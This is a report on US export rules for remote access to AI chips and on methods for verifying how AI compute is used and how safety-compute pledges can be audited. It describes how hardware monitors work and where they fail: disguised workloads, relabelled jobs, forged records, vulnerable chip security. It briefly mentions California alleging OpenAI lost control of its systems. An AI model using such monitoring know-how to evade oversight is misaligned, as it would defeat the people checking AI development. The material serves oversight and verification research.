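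BIS also extended the rule to installed chips by treating a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence even if the chips don't move. If the Malaysian data center had rented only 600 chips to covered companies when it bought its hardware, and another 200 a year later, its operator would need a licence at that point. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this applies even to an operator that did not help import the chips. The seller must warn the buyer about this requirement, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

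This fixes a weakness of one-time end-use statements. But the operator is usually the first to know that its tenants have changed, and it loses business if it reports the change.

### The exemption for recommender systems

One exemption in the November rule depends on what the chips are computing. A seller doesn't need a licence under the new data-center rule if the covered companies use the compute only for a *commercial recommender system* and the seller reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as the next video in an app. To qualify, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this, and WilmerHale notes that the definition excludes systems that generate new content. BIS says it exempted recommenders because they "do not pose the same national security threat".

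Of the tests in the two rules, this one comes closest to checking declared purpose, but it depends almost entirely on the tenant's word. The tenant tells the data center what its programs do, the data center tells the seller, and the seller files an online report. Neither Holland & Knight nor WilmerHale describes any independent test of the workload. The operator can count the rented chips and measure their power use, but it may not know what they are running, because tenants often control the software. A visit by an export control officer wouldn't establish that either.

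The tenant has better records, including its code, its job logs and the number of recommendations it served. An auditor with access to these could usefully check for forbidden jobs. Suppose such jobs use 1% of the tenant's chip-hours. If the auditor picks 100 chip-hours at random and looks up the job that was running in each, the chance of finding at least one forbidden job is 63%. With 300 chip-hours, it is 95%. The auditor would have to sample chip-hours rather than jobs, because one large training run might be a single line among thousands in the log. The calculation also assumes that the log is complete and that the auditor can recognise a forbidden job.

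The word "exclusively" makes a violation easier to prove, because a single chatbot training run would be enough. It also makes compliance harder to confirm, because the auditor has to rule out every other use. Companies that run shopping and video apps often develop language models too, so a tenant could have both kinds of work ready to run on the same chips.

Some cases would be hard to classify even with perfect records. A shop might use a language model to read product descriptions and decide which products to recommend. If the model was originally built to write text, it probably fails the "exclusively designed" condition, even though its current use is harmless.

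The definition sets no limit on quantity either. BIS could ask how many recommendations a tenant serves and how much computing each one takes, much as a chemical inspector compares how much thiodiglycol a factory uses with how much ink it makes. A tenant that rented ten times the computing its app needed would have to explain the excess. This would be a rough check, because companies can always use more compute to experiment with better recommenders.

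### Using more than half of a data center

BIS's other test is based on the share of a data center's compute that a covered company uses. It comes from a 2023 rule that requires a licence to export chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or another covered place. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that this requirement was still in force and applied to Chinese-headquartered companies located elsewhere, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). In the introduction to the November rule, BIS wrote that chips are also "for" a company that is the main remote user of a data center, meaning that it uses more than 50% of the total compute.

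This test can give a different answer from the 12-million threshold. In the Malaysian example, covered companies use 800 of 4,000 chips, which is over the threshold but only 20% of the data center. If a single Chinese company instead rented 600 of a data center's 1,000 chips, it would use 60% of the compute but stay below the threshold, at 9.5 million TPP.

BIS's phrase "total compute" could mean a data center's capacity or the compute its tenants actually use. A data center with 1,000 chips can provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose a Chinese tenant uses 300,000, other tenants use 200,000, and the remaining 220,000 go unused. The Chinese tenant then has 42% of the capacity but 60% of the compute used. The share also depends on the period measured, since a tenant might use 80% in one month and 20% in the next. OpenAI's 20% pledge was unclear in the same ways.

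The data center operator would measure these shares using contracts, invoices and records of which tenant had which chips. At the time of export, the seller may have only a forecast, because nobody has used the chips yet. BIS has told companies that broke the rule to submit a voluntary self-disclosure, but it hasn't announced regular audits of the shares.

Even so, an auditor could check this test much more easily than the recommender exemption. Tenants pay for what they rent, so the auditor could compare the operator's invoices with the tenants' payments, and the number of chips with the power bill, without reading any tenant's code. The main difficulty would be working out who the tenants are. One Chinese parent could rent through four companies in different countries, each with 15% of the compute, and an auditor would find the combined 60% only by tracing who owns them. BIS's wording also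 leaves unclear whether the shares of unrelated Chinese tenants are added together, as they appear to be for the 12-million threshold.

### Legal authority and workability

Lawyers have questioned whether BIS has the power to regulate remote access. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that a service providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR" (the export regulations) because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its powers to cloud computing. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law when BIS issued the November rule. Companies can argue that BIS wouldn't have needed the bill if it already had the power, though agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers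 they believe they have.

BIS can answer that it regulates the chips, not the service. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) says the rule treats remote access as another form of diversion, with the same risks as shipping the hardware to China. I think this argument is strongest for new exports, because BIS has long been able to require a licence when a seller knows its goods are going to a prohibited use. It is weaker for a foreign operator that has owned its chips for years and only changes who can log in. No goods move, so BIS has to rely on its broad reading of "transfer".

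BIS says the 50% test has applied since 2023, and this claim has drawn a separate objection. A data center that rented most of its chips to a Chinese company in 2024, believing this was legal, may now have to report itself. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about such earlier deals "contestable" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

BIS's guidance from May 2025 gives the companies some support. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS described supplying chips to train models for Chinese companies as a red flag for possible military-intelligence or weapons uses. If a data center's main user already needed a licence whatever it was training, a seller might have expected BIS to say so. But the guidance is compatible with such a requirement, because the red flag also applied to customers using less than half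 of a data center.

Other complaints are practical. Data centers that were already providing "significant" compute to covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't specifically define "significant" for this purpose, although BIS seems to mean the 12-million threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days, and that operators' contracts may not entitle them to the information they now need. A tenant that has promised its own clients confidentiality might refuse to name them, and under the new presumption that refusal could stop the data center from buying more chips.

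Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the compute for covered customers from the rest. Operators could then no longer move idle chips between the two groups, but each group's share of the compute would be easier to audit, since each group could have its own access list and power meter.

### Approved data centers and location checks

Previously, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also vet data center operators in advance. In 2024, its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a programme for "preapproved trusted end users" in certain countries, so that exporters could send them controlled equipment faster. In 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule split this programme in two and attached conditions. For example, some approved companies had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between certain countries.

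Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the November rule abolished the programme. The programme let BIS set conditions for an approved operator as a whole, although a trustworthy operator can still have a dishonest tenant. Under the new rule, BIS mostly depends on what individual sellers find out. A similar arrangement remains for the United Arab Emirates, where Holland & Knight describe an exception to a new licence requirement for deals that involve only certain preapproved entities.

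BIS chose a simpler test for five countries, based on the chips' destination. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller sends BIS monthly reports. An American company's data center in Malaysia must still follow the remote-access rule.

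The January rule doesn't require chips to report their location after export. The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location verification on exported advanced chips. As introduced, it would also require licence holders to tell BIS if they have credible information that someone has diverted a chip or tampered with it.

One proposed way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The method works only if the reply comes from that chip, so it also needs a secret key that the owner can't copy to another machine.

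Such a check could expose smuggling without a visit and would cost much less than sending officers to count racks. It would not detect the renting of chips, which the November rule targets, because rented chips don't move. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

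## Measuring what a computing cluster does

BIS's rules use a chip's location and power as a rough guide to what someone might compute on it. Researchers have proposed instruments that would measure the computing more directly.

| Instrument | Input | Output | Claim it reaches | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Serial numbers, sales records, spot checks | Number, type and place of chips | Location and capacity | Proposed |
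| Power metering | Electricity drawn by a chip, server or site | Chip-hours in use and a rough limit on operations | Part of activity | Tested on single chips |
| Network metering | Samples of the data that servers exchange | Whether the traffic fits the declared jobs | Activity | Proposed |
| Signed job records | The code, data and model that a chip handles | A certificate of how the chip produced a result | Activity | Limited version built |
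| Workload classification | Power readings or counters on the chip | "Training", "inference" or "other" | Broad type of activity | Tested on up to eight chips at once, and in simulations |
| Re-running samples | A job's code, data and saved stages | Whether the job gives the declared result | Activity, for declared jobs | Limited experiments |

None of these instruments can establish the purpose of a cluster's computation. As far as published work shows, no outside inspector is using any of them on a commercial AI cluster.

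### Counting the chips

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors follow random samples of chips from the factory until their owners destroy them, confirming where each chip is and who owns it. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to copy. Inspectors would also have to trace chips sold before the system began, though they could exempt people who own only a few.

A fairly small sample can reveal missing chips. If a company has secretly moved 1,000 of its 100,000 declared chips, inspectors who check for 300 of the declared chips, chosen at random, have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This sampling cannot detect chips the company never declared, so the count has to start at the factory.

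*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists other ways to find undeclared sites, including customs records, satellite images of waste heat, and electricity use. These are more useful for identifying suspicious sites than for confirming what they do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the power draw of 10,000 H100-class chips at about 10 megawatts. A utility would notice that load but couldn't tell from its size alone that it was for AI. Wasil and colleagues also think that inspectors visiting a known data center would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect a forbidden training run.

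### Power and network meters

A power meter indicates fairly well whether a chip is busy. Baker and colleagues suggest putting a meter on the unit that supplies power to each server, which would let inspectors count the chip-hours in use. Cloud companies already bill customers in chip-hours.

It is much harder to tell how much computing a chip did in a busy hour. The energy an operation takes depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values it multiplies, and the meter shows only total energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this uncertainty on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in the declared number format. (The figure can exceed 100% because chips handle some formats faster than others.) With the strictest extra checks,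 which included re-running the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%. Both figures are upper limits, so the amount someone could actually hide may be smaller.

Inspectors could also start from the declared job and work out how long it should have taken:

chip-hours needed = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the job's necessary operations. The H200's peak speed is about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per hour. At 40% utilisation, a training job of 10²⁴ operations needs about 702,000 chip-hours, and at 50% it needs about 561,000. If a company and an inspector assumed these two rates but agreed on everything else, their estimates would differ by about 140,000 chip-hours. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job and how well engineers have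 tuned it.

A *network tap* copies some of the data that servers send each other. Its samples could show whether the servers exchanged the kind of data the declared jobs would produce. At 100 gigabytes per second, the traffic through one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap could keep only a small random sample. Inspectors would need the keys to any encrypted traffic. They would then have to work out which programs had produced the traffic, and Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. A tap between individual chips would show more, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their fastest and most closely guarded components to install one.

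### Records that the chips sign

A data center keeps job logs, but its owner can edit them. Baker and colleagues propose that the chips issue a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model. Each chip would sign its certificates with a secret key that the owner can't read. *Secure boot*, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software, could stop the owner from deleting certificates or turning off certification.

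Such certificates would be far better evidence than the logs IBM's employee reviewed in China, because they would identify the code itself. Developers have released a limited version as open-source software.

This evidence is hard to trust because it comes from hardware held by the company under inspection. Researchers working alone on small budgets have broken the security features of leading chip makers. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security technologies. Engineers can't fix some flaws after the chips are made, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

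### Telling training from inference

Training changes a model's internal numbers, which takes more energy than running the model (inference) and leaves a recognisable pattern. Several experiments in 2026 used this pattern to tell training from inference.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects AI training using counters built into Nvidia chips. Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The classifier, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy on runs not used to build it. When built with data from eight types of chip, it was more than 99% accurate on ordinary jobs on the ninth. These results depend on the readings being genuine, so the method needs tamper-resistant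 chips that sign their readings.

The classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work, but many of its alarms would still be false in a data center that does little training. If 50 of every 1,000 readings came from training, it would raise about 49 correct alarms and 29 false ones. Inspectors would need to wait for repeated alarms before investigating.

Inspectors who use their own sensor don't have to rely on the operator's counters. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, and the researchers tested it on models it had not seen before. The easiest moment to recognise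 was when the chip updated the model's parameters. The largest model had 21 billion parameters, and the experiment didn't test whether a classifier trained on one chip would work on another.

Inspectors would find it easier to install one power meter for a whole site than a sensor on every chip. During a large training run, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In tests, all on simulated power data, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Other work with a similar rhythm can also set it off.

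An operator with a reason to disguise its jobs makes all of this harder.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests whether a chip's activity looks like the work its operator declared. Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 GPU for 23.4 hours and built a detector using only recordings of declared work, which here meant inference and idle time. The detector caught all 188 periods of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Less than half an hour of that declared work was inference, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often the detector would raise false alarms in a busy data center.

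The detector needs recordings of every kind of declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the detector raised an alarm during 99.97% of the chip's idle time. A company that serves the same few models all day could probably supply a complete set of recordings. A research cluster, where most safety research would take place, would have much more trouble because its staff try new things every week.

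An alarm from this detector indicates undeclared work, which might be a harmless physics simulation. Kimpson compares it to an *anomaly* in the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. An anomaly leads to an investigation but doesn't establish a violation. He also compares the recordings to the *templates* proposed for checking nuclear warheads. Inspectors would record the radiation from one real warhead and compare others with it, so they would have to know that the first warhead was genuine. The recordings of declared work have the same weakness, so inspectors would need to supervise them and then test the detector with known training runs.

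The difference between training and inference may also become less useful to inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may come to look more alike as AI systems change. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) reject numerical precision as a way to tell them apart, because developers have also trained large models at low precision. They think inspectors might instead watch for changes to a model's internal numbers in memory, and estimated that this method was less than three years away.

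Even a perfect classifier would do little to verify a claim that a cluster is used for safety research, because safety teams and product teams both train and run models.

### Re-running part of a job

Developers save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, as they train it. An inspector who has the code, the data and the checkpoints can pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, start from the earlier one, and repeat the training between them. If the result is close to the later checkpoint, the developer's account of that part of the training is probably true. To check inference, the inspector can regenerate a random sample of the model's answers and compare them with the originals.

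The amount of computing an inspector has to repeat depends on how small a falsehood the inspector wants to catch. If a company has made up 50 of a job's 1,000 segments, re-running 60 segments gives about a 95% chance of hitting at least one of the false ones, and takes 6% of the original computing. If only ten segments are false, the inspector has to re-run about 260 for the same chance, which takes 26% of the original computing.

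Hardware introduces small random differences, so an honest company's results may not repeat exactly and the inspector has to allow some error. In the experiments Baker and colleagues cite, these differences were small compared with the signs of a false record. A successful repeat isn't conclusive, since someone might be able to construct a record that repeats correctly without doing the original training. Requiring a random starting point and a random order for the data would make this harder. Researchers have done only limited tests of these defences, and a fixed random order doesn't suit training in which the model generates its own data as it goes.

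When inspectors re-run jobs, they test only the ones the company has declared. To look for undeclared jobs, they need to check whether the declared jobs account for all the computing the chips did.

### A balance in chip-hours

The figures in this example are invented. Inspectors have confirmed that a company has 100,000 chips. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the chips could provide 876 million chip-hours. Meters show them in use 90% of the time.

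| | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available | 876.0 |
| Idle | 87.6 |
| In use, according to the meters | 788.4 |
| Declared jobs | 765.0 |
| Unexplained | 23.4 |

The gap is 3% of the metered total. Some of it could have an innocent explanation, such as jobs that crashed or tests that nobody logged. A meter error of 1% would account for 7.9 million chip-hours, a third of the gap.

Still, 3% of a large cluster is a lot of computing, equal to about 2,670 chips running all year. At 40% utilisation, that many H200s could do about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Wasil and colleagues estimate that the most powerful models of 2024 each took roughly 10²⁵ operations to train, so the gap would be enough to train about three of them.

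The gap also matters more when the claim is about a small part of the total. If the company says that 20% of its metered computing went to safety research, it is claiming 157.7 million chip-hours, and the unexplained 23.4 million equals 15% of that. If the company had calculated its 20% from the declared jobs, it would be claiming 153 million. The true share of metered computing would then be 19.4% if none of the missing work was safety research and 22.4% if all of it was.

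So the balance can limit how much work a company left out. It can't detect a false label. Say the company did 97.7 million chip-hours of safety research and then relabelled a 60-million-chip-hour capabilities job as safety work:

| Million chip-hours | Before relabelling | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Declared safety research | 97.7 | 157.7 |
| Other declared jobs | 667.3 | 607.3 |
| All declared jobs | 765.0 | 765.0 |
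| Unexplained | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Safety share of metered use | 12.4% | 20.0% |

The declared share rises by more than half, while the total and the gap stay the same. Re-running the job wouldn't expose the relabelling either, because the company did run it. A dishonest ink maker would have to invent sales and deliveries, but a company that relabels a job has nothing similar to invent, because the job used the same chips and electricity under either name.

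### What remains to be measured

In some ways, chips are easier to account for than chemicals or microbes. They don't multiply, so once an inspector has counted them, the number can't grow unless somebody delivers more. They are also solid objects with serial numbers, which makes counting them more exact than measuring a liquid in a tank. But a fixed number of chips can still become more dangerous, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less computing.

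Chip use is harder to account for afterwards. UNSCOM could weigh Iraq's leftover growth medium years after the purchase, but a company can't store unused chip-hours for an inspector to count. A finished job also leaves no residue on the chips, so the inspector has to install the meters before the year begins and protect the records until the inspection is over.

Nuclear inspectors have more to measure than inspectors of a computing cluster would, because plutonium stays radioactive for many thousands of years after a reactor produces it. The IAEA's methods for watching buildings might transfer to computing better than its methods for measuring material. The IAEA uses cameras that reveal if someone has tampered with them, and it checks facilities during construction for hidden rooms and pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest both for data centers, where a hidden room might contain undeclared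 servers.

The IAEA also often learns of violations from governments' intelligence agencies. AI inspectors would probably need the same help, since a chip-hour balance covers only the clusters they know about.

### Getting an answer without the secrets

A company could reasonably refuse to show inspectors its models, data and code, because a competitor who obtained them could skip years of work. *Confidential verification* would let inspectors ask a question about this material and receive only the answer. When OPCW inspectors analyse a chemical sample, they use restricted software for much the same reason.

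One method relies on *Confidential Computing*, a security feature of some recent AI chips:

1. The company and the inspectors agree on a program that will run the test, and both examine its code.
2. The company encrypts its model or job records, and the inspectors encrypt their test questions.
3. The chip decrypts both sets of material only for the agreed program.
4. The program runs the test and releases a short result, such as "pass" or "fail".
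5. The chip signs the result to show that it came from the agreed program.

The short result keeps inspectors from copying the company's model. Twenty yes-or-no answers contain at most 20 bits of information, while a model with 100 billion internal numbers of 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion. A single answer might still reveal a valuable secret, such as whether the company uses a particular training method, so the company will want to see the questions first. But it may then be able to prepare the model to pass. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreed program could instead limit what the inspectors' tests can do, for example by letting the tests run the model but not read its internal numbers.

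The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of system with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. They used it to run confidential safety tests on AI models. Testing a model is simpler than checking a year of job records, and the chips had the security weaknesses already described.

With a *trusted cluster*, inspectors would not rely on the company's chips. They would provide and guard a small set of computers, so they could trust the results. The company would control the room around the computers and everything that left it, so it could keep its secrets. The company would need to block radio signals, search people for storage devices and supervise the operators.

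*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar aim for cloud customers, which is to let a regulator check their jobs without seeing their code or data. For a safety pledge, the agreed program could read a year of signed job records, add up the chip-hours under each label, and report only whether safety research made up at least 20% of the total. The public would not learn about the company's projects or the size of its cluster. But the program would use the company's own labels, so in the relabelled example it would report that the company had met the pledge unless the inspectors had given it a way to test what counts as safety research.

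## Testing a declared share for safety research

To test a company's labels, inspectors need a rule for which jobs count as safety research. One option is to copy the chemical treaty and write a list. Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of research compute in a year, divided as follows (the figures are invented):

| Activity | Units | Safety share if the list stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) | 40 | 4% |
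| Dangerous-capability evaluations (testing, for example, whether a model could help someone build a weapon) | 60 | 10% |
| Robustness training (making a model harder to trick into misbehaving) | 50 | 15% |
| Training on human preferences (rewarding the kinds of answer that people rate highly) | 150 | 30% |
| Other research | 700 | |

The company could reasonably defend reporting 10%, 15% or 30% from the same records. The 10% covers work that examines a model without changing it. The 15% adds training meant to prevent misuse, and the 30% adds a technique that OpenAI listed in 2023 as a way to align AI with what people intend. If the company had promised 20%, it would have kept its promise only if that technique counted as safety research.

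"Interpretability" is a name that a team gives to its work, whereas "thiodiglycol" refers to a specific chemical. The AI research lab Goodfire, for instance, plans to use its interpretability tools at OpenAI to "monitor training runs, debug undesired behavior, and improve alignment", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Debugging a training run can also improve the product, so even the first row of the table may include some capabilities work.

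### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to track how AI companies allocate compute, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that about 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety work in a sample week in July. Anthropic called this figure conservative because it had counted as capability work any compute that advanced safety and capability equally.

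This is easier to check than OpenAI's 20% pledge, since it specifies a total, a period and a rule for ties. But somebody still has to judge whether the benefits are equal. Suppose the invented company counts each job entirely as safety or capabilities work, whichever benefits more, and counts ties as capabilities. The safety share is 15% if its staff think preference training benefits both equally, but doubles to 30% if they think 51% of the benefit goes to safety.

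The company could instead divide each job between the two. If it estimates that half of its preference training was for safety, the total safety share is 22.5%, and changing that estimate by one percentage point moves the total by only 0.15 points. This method is less erratic, but no instrument can measure how much of the training was for safety. To reach a 20% pledge, the company would only have to argue that a third of it was.

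The estimate also covers only one week, 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Suppose a company normally uses 1,000 units of research compute a week, of which 60 go to safety. If it pauses a training run that uses 400 of the other units, the safety share rises from 6% to 10% even though the company has done no more safety research.

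The 6% also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's pledge, because the pledge applied to all the compute the company had secured. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that had gone to research, and 6% of the research spending to safety, safety research would have cost about $300 million, or 3% of the total.

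Press reports already disagree about what the figure means. The Indian Express reports that the safety share was 12% for research done by AI, whereas EconoTimes reports that 12% was the portion of research compute used for AI-driven research. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6% and 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring". Monitoring is a different activity from research. Anthropic screens every action that its internal AI agents take, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Those checks use compute and make the agents safer, but a company could run them for years without learning anything new about how to make AI safe.

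### The compute a project needs

The chemical treaty's other method is to check whether the quantity fits the purpose. An auditor can often do the same for compute by estimating how much a particular experiment needs. Suppose an interpretability team says it recorded what happened inside a model with 100 billion *parameters* (internal numbers) while the model read a trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). As a rule of thumb, an ordinary model does about two operations per parameter for each token, so the experiment needs about 2 × 10²³ operations. On H200 chips at 40% utilisation, that takes about 140,000 chip-hours. If the company declared 1.4 million chip-hours for the experiment, it needs to explain the other 1.26 million.

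There may be a good explanation. Experiments fail, and the team may have repeated this one on ten versions of the model. The auditor could then ask for ten sets of results, much as a chemical inspector would ask the ink maker for delivery notes. Such requests would make it hard for a company to hide a large training run under the name of a small project.

The method works less well for evaluations, because a company can justify almost any amount of testing by looking for rarer behaviour. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. If it misbehaves once in a million runs, they need about 3 million. Both tests are legitimate, but the second uses a thousand times as much compute. The ink maker's sales limit how much thiodiglycol it needs, but sales don't limit how much testing an AI company can justify.

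### When one job serves both ends

The case for counting preference training as safety work is that it makes a model more likely to do what people want, and a model that doesn't could be dangerous. But OpenAI kept its 2023 pledge separate from its existing safety work on current models, which were already made using preference training. By that reasoning, a company shouldn't count work it needs to do anyway to sell its product.

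An auditor could turn this into a test by asking whether the company would have run the job even if it had no safety benefit. A company that sells chatbots would almost certainly still train them on human preferences. For evidence, the auditor could check, for example, whether a manager's budget request justified the job by expected sales or by a particular risk. But under this test, if a safety technique turns out to please customers, the company's safety share falls even though it is doing the same work.

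AI systems that do research are harder to classify. OpenAI proposed building an automated alignment researcher, arguing that people will need help to supervise systems much smarter than they are. If that is right, building one could be among the most useful safety projects. But a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests that AI is already speeding up capabilities research at Anthropic.

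*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's report of November 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' capabilities at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. METR is very uncertain about the figure and wouldn't be surprised by a true rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Even the lower figure would mean faster capabilities research, so a company can't reasonably count the whole cost of an automated researcher as safety work.

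A fairer method is to divide the compute used to train the automated researcher according to its later work. If training takes 100 units of compute, and a tenth of the researcher's work over the next year is on safety, the company would count 10 units as safety research. The auditor could check that fraction against the tasks staff gave the researcher. The drawback is that the company wouldn't know its safety share for the training year until a year later.

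Evaluations can help a company decide whether a model is safe enough to release. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (The Decoder) reports that Anthropic's chief executive called for mandatory outside tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make these risks arrive sooner. But a test of how well a model attacks computers also shows engineers where it programs poorly. METR used benchmark scores from unreleased models to measure how fast Anthropic's capabilities were growing, and a developer could use the same scores to choose what to train next.

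An auditor could trace what happened after a test. The test probably served safety if a bad result delayed a release or led to a new safeguard, but probably didn't if engineers used the result only to improve the next model's score. OpenAI intends to give one outside assessor, Transluce, information in early 2027 on how its evaluation results affect release decisions. Many tests will have both effects, but the auditor could at least exclude from the safety total those that never influenced a safety decision.

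The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei has called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. He was arguing for more time to study them, but without some limit, a company could stretch that point to count every training run as safety research, because each one creates something for safety researchers to study. A workable rule would therefore exclude the computing used to train a model that the company meant to build anyway.

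### How this differs from arms control

A chemical inspector who finds any amount of undeclared nerve agent has found a breach. No single job on an AI cluster is a breach, because safety research and capabilities research are both lawful and only the proportion is in dispute. The auditor's work is therefore easier in one respect than the chemical inspector's, since an error of a percentage point or two rarely matters.

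The auditor could pick 400 chip-hours at random and classify the job running in each. If the true safety share is 20%, the estimate would usually fall within 4 percentage points of it, or within 1.6 points with 2,500 chip-hours. But a larger sample can't settle whether preference training counts as safety research, and in the invented company that decision alone changes the share by 15 points.

A government with a secret weapons programme wants to hide work from inspectors, while a company with a safety pledge wants credit for as much safety work as possible. An auditor can therefore refuse to count any job the company can't document, much as a tax office treats deductions. If the company claims 200 units and produces convincing records for 120, the auditor reports 12%. This gives the company a reason to keep good records, but also a reason to overstate its safety work in them.

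Companies are also easier to compel than states. A legislature can subpoena their documents, and a court can order them to hand over evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over incidents in which, the state says, the company lost control of its systems. Employees can also leave and speak publicly. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* recalls that Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company had not kept its 20% commitment. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can stop, whereas members of the chemical treaty must admit inspectors.

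There are few enough sites for inspectors to stay at each one. Anthropic has given access to six METR employees. If they worked there full time for a year, they would spend about 1,300 working days on one company, more than the 755 inspector-days the OPCW spent on all its Schedule 2 inspections in 2024. They would also have many records to read, because AI researchers leave behind code, budgets, job logs and messages.

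But the AI company itself holds almost all of this evidence. A chip maker or cloud provider could confirm the company's total compute, much as suppliers told UNSCOM what Iraq had ordered, but neither would have an independent record of which jobs were for safety. To identify those jobs, auditors depend on the company's internal documents and on staff who are free to contradict those documents.

### The embedded evaluators

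On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the processes used to train them. According to Business Today's *AI safety warning*, they would have access comparable to that of internal risk-assessment teams, within legal, security and confidentiality limits. They could also publish significant findings without the company suppressing unfavourable ones. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

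A promise to spend a share of compute on safety is a commitment, so checking it would fit Amodei's description. Five days later, Anthropic said its evaluators would monitor metrics such as those it had just published, which include compute allocation. As far as public reports show, nobody outside the company has yet checked the 6% figure.

The two companies and the evaluators then had to agree on terms. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report that on 5 October both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

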